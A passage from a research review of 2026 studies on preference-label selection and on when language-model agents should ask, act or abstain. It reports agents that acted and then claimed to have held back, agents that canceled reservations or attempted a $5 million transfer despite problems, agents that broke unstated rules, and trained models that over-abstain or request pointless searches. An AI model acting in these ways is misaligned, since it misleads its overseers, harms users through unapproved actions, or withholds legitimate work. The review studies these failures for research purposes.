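The AERO result also weakens two explanations that Oh and colleagues offer: that answers from the current model are already so informative that it hardly matters which ones are selected, and that modern pretrained models need so little adjustment that better labels make little difference. Singhal and colleagues started with pretrained models of similar size and used answers from the current model, yet still found a gain. Oh and colleagues say the question remains open for models with 70 billion parameters or more, where pretraining might leave even less room for improvement.

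The source of the answers probably matters more than whether training is online. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a good answer with a terrible one because they had 30 very different models. When they kept only the 15 largest, performance fell substantially, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest remained competitive with all 30. A single model's answers to one prompt are likely to be more alike, so a rule that selects pairs with large gaps has fewer to choose from. This may be another reason the large-gap step in *Random Is Hard to Beat* didn't help.

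The best question also depends on what the developer is training. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for almost the opposite of a large gap. Their goal is a reward model that puts every pair in the right order, so they ask about close calls that the data haven't settled. For each pair they compute

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference in reward|

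Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3, give or take 2, and another has an estimated difference of 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is more uncertain, but the order of that pair is settled because the whole range, 1 to 5, is above zero. The remaining uncertainty, which is the margin of error minus the estimated difference, is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the learner requests a human label for the second.

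The saving can be large in theory. Zhao and Jun give an example with d unrelated pairs, where one has a small true difference ε and the others have a difference of 1. A rule that chooses pairs only by margin of error needs about d/ε² labels, because it keeps choosing pairs that are already settled. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

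Zhao and Jun tested their rule on comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which contains real human choices. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons it selected predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained on comparisons selected at random or by four other active methods. This is the best evidence here that choosing questions can save human labels, but the reward model was a simple one trained on fixed features from Gemma 2. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model would improve the final language model.

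Another of their experiments shows why asking only about close calls can fail. They created 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs differed from one another in very few ways. A rule that always picked the pair with the smallest estimated difference kept choosing hard pairs and gathered too little information about the rest. An active learner looking for the exact cutoff between bright and dim tank photos would waste its questions in much the same way.

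### A ranking is easier than a threshold

A system that selects questions only needs to rank them by uncertainty. If it overstated every uncertainty tenfold, the ranking would stay the same and it would select the same questions. Asghari and colleagues' system picks the most disputed pair for every prompt, so it selects one question per prompt no matter how much it has learned about the rater's preferences.

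Singhal and colleagues set a new threshold for each batch by looking for the natural break between low and high scores. If four prompts have disagreement scores of 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.1, the last two go to the rater, and they still would if every score were a tenth as large. This is a sensible way to allocate human labels, but it can't show whether the ensemble has learned enough to label the other two prompts. When they added a fixed minimum confidence for the ensemble's own labels, the system used about 38,000 labels instead of 27,300 and did slightly worse.

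A learner that has to report inadequate supervision needs a threshold that means the same thing in every batch, so that it can find that all the cases in a batch are settled, or that none are. Ranking cases well by uncertainty doesn't guarantee such a threshold. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that its main score trades calibration against the ability to separate good predictions from bad ones, so a high score doesn't show that a method's stated uncertainty is accurate.

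Zhao and Jun come closest to a trustworthy threshold. Their theoretical algorithm stops when it has settled the order of every pair in its pool, and they prove that, with high probability, all those orders are correct. But the proof assumes that a weighted sum of the model's fixed features determines how likely raters are to prefer each answer, an assumption called realizability. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if those features leave out something raters care about.

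## Do language-model agents stop and ask when they should?

An agent has to decide in each case whether to act or ask, and the right threshold for asking depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with a question. Suppose a wrong action does 20 units of harm, a question does 1, and the supervisor's answer always prevents the mistake. If the agent's chance of being wrong is p, acting does 20p units of harm on average, so the agent should ask whenever p is above 1/20, or 5%.

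An agent that estimates its chance of error at 2% when the truth is 10% will act without asking. Its estimate implies an average loss of 0.4, but the true average is 2, twice the loss from asking. The opposite error does less harm here. An agent that estimates 10% when the truth is 2% will ask, losing 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.4. The threshold for asking also rises if the supervisor may not know the answer. If a question prevents the mistake only half the time, it is worth asking only when the chance of error is above 10%.

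An agent with an accurate estimate can still fail if the estimate does not affect what the agent does. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this happens often.

### Tasks that an agent should not finish

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair is fine to carry out, while the other is nearly identical but has a single problem that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records. The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

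Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, while the average was 45.7%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they shouldn't. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, passing 91.7% of the former and 43.6% of the latter. Only Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

Models that are better at tasks aren't necessarily better at abstaining when they should. Models that passed the first task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the second. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly found that training models to reason reduced abstention in question answering by 24% on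 average.

Under the ask-or-act rule, agents should be more careful when a mistake would change something in the world. Liu and colleagues found no sign that they are. Among pairs where the model had passed the first task, it abstained correctly on 57.2% of those that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 58.6% of those that only asked for information.

The failures varied in seriousness. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no harmful action but didn't explain why it had stopped. In 19.7% it carried on, and in 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have held back. Given contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models canceled the existing reservation before mentioning the contradiction. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them. In 74% of the failures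 where the problem came to light during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output.

*Agentic Abstention*, a concurrent study by Luo and colleagues, also measures how quickly agents stop. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts existing shopping, command-line and question-answering tests so that some tasks are impossible, either because of the instruction or because something is missing from the environment.

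Robots that answer questions about their surroundings have a similar problem. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to write questions for a robot about videos of indoor scenes. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked information the robot would need. They built a test with 1,636 questions that a robot shouldn't answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognized 42.79% of them, compared with 91.17% for people. GPT-5 recognized 22.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized 1.04%.

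Gemini recognized 86.3% of questions about things the video couldn't show, such as the area of a bedroom, as unanswerable. But when asked what was on "the white cabinet" in a video with several, it nearly always answered anyway. It recognized the problem in 4.4% of such questions, and no model did so in more than 11%, compared with 89% for people. Asking "which one?" would solve the problem in these cases, and the KnowNo kitchen robot asked just that when it had two bowls to choose from.

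### Acting on evidence that contains no information

Professional-looking data can make an agent more likely to act. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave 12 models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether a stock will close higher in ten trading days. Each model could search the web, decline or give a probability, and any probability counted as committing to an answer. The models committed 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators.

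The main control tests whether the information in the panel matters or only its appearance. For 24 market events, Aggarwal replaced some or all of the numbers with figures for the same asset from another date, so that nothing looked wrong.

| What the model saw | Committed to an answer |
|---|---|
| Short panel | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real numbers | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators replaced | 38.3% |
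| Full panel, every number replaced | 36.8% |

(The paper sometimes calls the first row "no panel at all", but its methods section lists a price, a recent change and two indicators for that row.) False numbers had about the same effect as real ones.

Two more controls rule out simple explanations for why the models committed. The models weren't confused by the panels, because they correctly answered 99.9% of questions that the data shown could settle, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. They could also tell which questions were unanswerable. When Aggarwal told them to decide first whether a question was answerable, they called 90% of the full-panel questions unpredictable. They then committed on only 0.4% of the full-panel and bare questions they had called unpredictable. This instruction reduced commitment on the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction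 to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

Three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the effect in the replacement experiment. Three other models nearly always committed, and four never did, although one of those four mostly gave unreadable output. Most commitments were also mild. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. A forecast of 53% for something close to a coin flip does little harm, although the forecasts as a whole were slightly worse than always giving 50%. The uncertainty here is also aleatoric, so asking the supervisor wouldn't help and the agent should decline.

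### Signals that don't reach the action

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap inside the networks. They studied when a model needs a tool such as a calculator or a search engine. A model can add 12 and 7 unaided, for example, but probably can't multiply two numbers in the trillions. They made each model answer without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the answer was wrong. They then trained a probe on the model's hidden states from just before it began to respond.

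The probe learned from 900 examples and was tested on 2,250 others. Across six models, it ranked a question that needed a tool above one that didn't 89–96% of the time, far better than the models' own stated reasoning did. Asking Llama-3.3-70B to reason about the decision first lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it described tool calls that it never made.

The probe may have succeeded partly by recognizing the enormous numbers or invented events in the hardest questions, which requires no information about the model's ability. But it also scored 83–91% on the medium questions, which most models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the opening words of the model's response, such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Changing the prompt reduced calls by 4.2% with a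 similar loss of accuracy.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model was about to call a tool. In nearly every model, the predictions correlated at 0.4 or higher with what the model did, across many layers and positions. A developer might therefore be able to detect both the need for a tool and the coming action, and intervene when they conflict.

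It is less clear that this would work for questions to users. Researchers can test whether a model needs a tool by taking the tool away, but they have no equally simple way to label requests that leave something out. And if nothing in the prompt or the agent's environment hints at a missing requirement, the hidden states can't show that it is missing.

### Coding from unclear instructions

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents notice such gaps in software and database tasks. The benchmark removes information, makes requests ambiguous or adds contradictions, and many of these gaps become apparent only once the agent has started work. With complete information, models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had a tool for asking a person but had to decide for themselves when to use it, they solved only 4–24%.

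An agent can ask often and still have a low pass rate, because it must resolve every gap in a task to pass. If a task has three gaps and the agent asks about each 60% of the time, it will ask about all three only about 22% of the time.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of gaps in agents' instructions. It took 48 command-line and office tasks and created versions of each in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking the original rules, including any that the request no longer mentioned.

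Nobody replied to the agents' questions. To estimate how much a complete reply would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average result when given the full instructions.

| Instructions | Finished | Followed the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
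| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row is the most worrying because agents without the constraints finished as many tasks as before but broke a rule in every one. The small estimated gain implies that they asked in only about 4% of these runs, compared with roughly 30% when the goal was missing. A missing goal gives an agent an obvious reason to ask, but an agent that is missing a rule can finish the task without noticing anything wrong, like the brightness classifier with the cloudy tank.

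It seems fair to judge agents by rules they never received, because real users also leave out rules and an agent can ask before it opens something that looks private. By this estimate, asking every time would raise success to 76.5% in every row.

The harness also had a large effect on how often agents asked. Across the six kinds of unclear instructions, agents built on the same models asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in only 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Without replies, NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 points below that of the Codex harness, but with the estimated replies it was 6.4 points above. A developer may therefore be able to get an agent to ask more often without retraining the model.

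But asking doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project. In the paper's running example, a user whose checkout page keeps timing out asks for a module that retries payments. The payment records show that timed-out orders have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user hasn't seen this, so they can't warn the agent.

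Their benchmark, TiGanEval, contains 64 tasks of this kind. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. A simulated user described the consequences after each failed attempt, but a gap remained after four attempts. When told to treat the instruction as evidence, inspect the project and ask when necessary, the models recovered 16 to 34 points on a score that gives partial credit. In cases like these, the agent should investigate first and ask only about what it can't learn from the project.

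Agents can also ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies agents that can ask only before they start coding, warns that extra questions can waste the user's time without improving the result, partly because irrelevant answers clutter the agent's context. Some tests also make asking easier than it is in practice. *ClarEval* (2026) removes details from short programming problems, but its system prompt tells the agent to ask if an instruction is ambiguous, so a good score wouldn't show that the agent asks without a reminder.

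### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides usage data for Claude Code, its coding agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for stopping were:

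| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude asks more on harder tasks, as the ask-or-act rule recommends, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. A more basic limit is that the data cover only the questions Claude asked, not the ones it should have asked, so an agent could double its questions on complex tasks and still miss most of the points where it should ask.

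Mistakes in ordinary use are probably much less harmful than in the 20-to-1 example. Only 0.8% of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its wider customer base appeared irreversible. If undoing a wrong edit is only twice as much trouble as answering a question, the agent should act unless its chance of error is above 50%. With a single threshold for every action, the agent would therefore ask either too often about routine edits or too rarely before the few actions that can't be undone.

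Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, which rises to over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Because they check fewer actions beforehand, they depend more on the agent to raise a problem before it acts.

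### What training achieves

Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* used reinforcement learning to reward a 32-billion-parameter model for asking about real gaps and avoiding needless questions, and the model's requests for help became better calibrated.

Aggarwal trained a much smaller model, with three billion parameters, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases included a panel of useless data. Some answerable cases included a panel that settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining every case with a panel. The trained model never committed to an answer on the original 40 stock questions, and it still answered every question that the data could settle. But when given two prices, it requested a web search on 27 of the 40 stock questions, although no search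 can reveal a future price.

Aggarwal tested whether the model had simply learned to decline any question about the future. The test used answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as what number a covered die shows. The model declined none of the 48 answerable questions and all 54 of the unanswerable ones.

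The training held up poorly, however, when the prompt asked for only a decision and a probability, with no room for reasoning. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78% across 11 trained versions. Most versions still rarely committed on unanswerable questions, but some requested pointless searches instead of declining. One version, trained on 516 of the cases, committed on all 48 of the crypto and weather questions that came with a data panel. Many companies require such rigid formats so that other software can read the output. Developers should therefore test a trained agent in the exact format they will use.

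Training can also make a model abstain too much. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained one model in two roles, to search for documents and to answer questions from them. The answering role earned a point for a correct answer if the documents were sufficient, and for abstaining if they weren't. Suppose the documents have a 60% chance of being sufficient, and the model gets half of its answers right when they are. Answering then earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0.4, so the model does better to abstain even though the documents are probably sufficient. If it does this throughout training, it may never learn to answer harder questions. Park and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the model practice at answering from sufficient documents mixed with irrelevant ones.

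*EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most practical results, from work on an assistant for online merchants at Shopify. A large model coordinates the work and passes requests to smaller specialized models called sub-agents. Previously, a sub-agent that couldn't fulfill a request often produced something that looked like an answer. For example, the system had no filters for age or gender, so when a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50, the sub-agent searched for those words among the customer tags, and the assistant reported that there were no such customers.

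EARS trains the sub-agent to return one of four reasons why it can't proceed: the request is ambiguous, necessary information is missing, the sub-agent lacks the required function, or the request belongs to a different sub-agent. The sub-agent also gives a short explanation, and the coordinator can then ask the merchant a question, try another sub-agent or explain the limitation. The training data contained 13,853 real interactions, including 1,086 that called for abstention. Xie and colleagues labeled the interactions with four language models and accepted an abstention label only if all four agreed.

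The share of requests that the sub-agents handled correctly rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Listing the four reasons in the prompt without any training raised it only to 70.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from the sub-agent that groups customers, which should have abstained on almost a quarter of its requests. The sub-agent that writes sales reports rarely needed to abstain, and its score hardly changed. In a separate test on 2,000 real requests, human experts rated 84% of the new system's sessions successful, compared with 71.5% for the old one.

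The experts judged 93% of the sub-agents' abstentions correct, but the sub-agents abstained in only 70% of the cases where they should have. Given an overall accuracy of 93%, that means about 20 needless abstentions and 120 missed ones in the 2,000 requests. Requiring all four models to agree probably contributed to this imbalance, since it was meant to avoid labeling answerable requests as unanswerable. That may be sensible for sales reports, where a merchant can often correct a mistake easily, but it would be a poor choice for the bank transfers in *AgentAbstain*.
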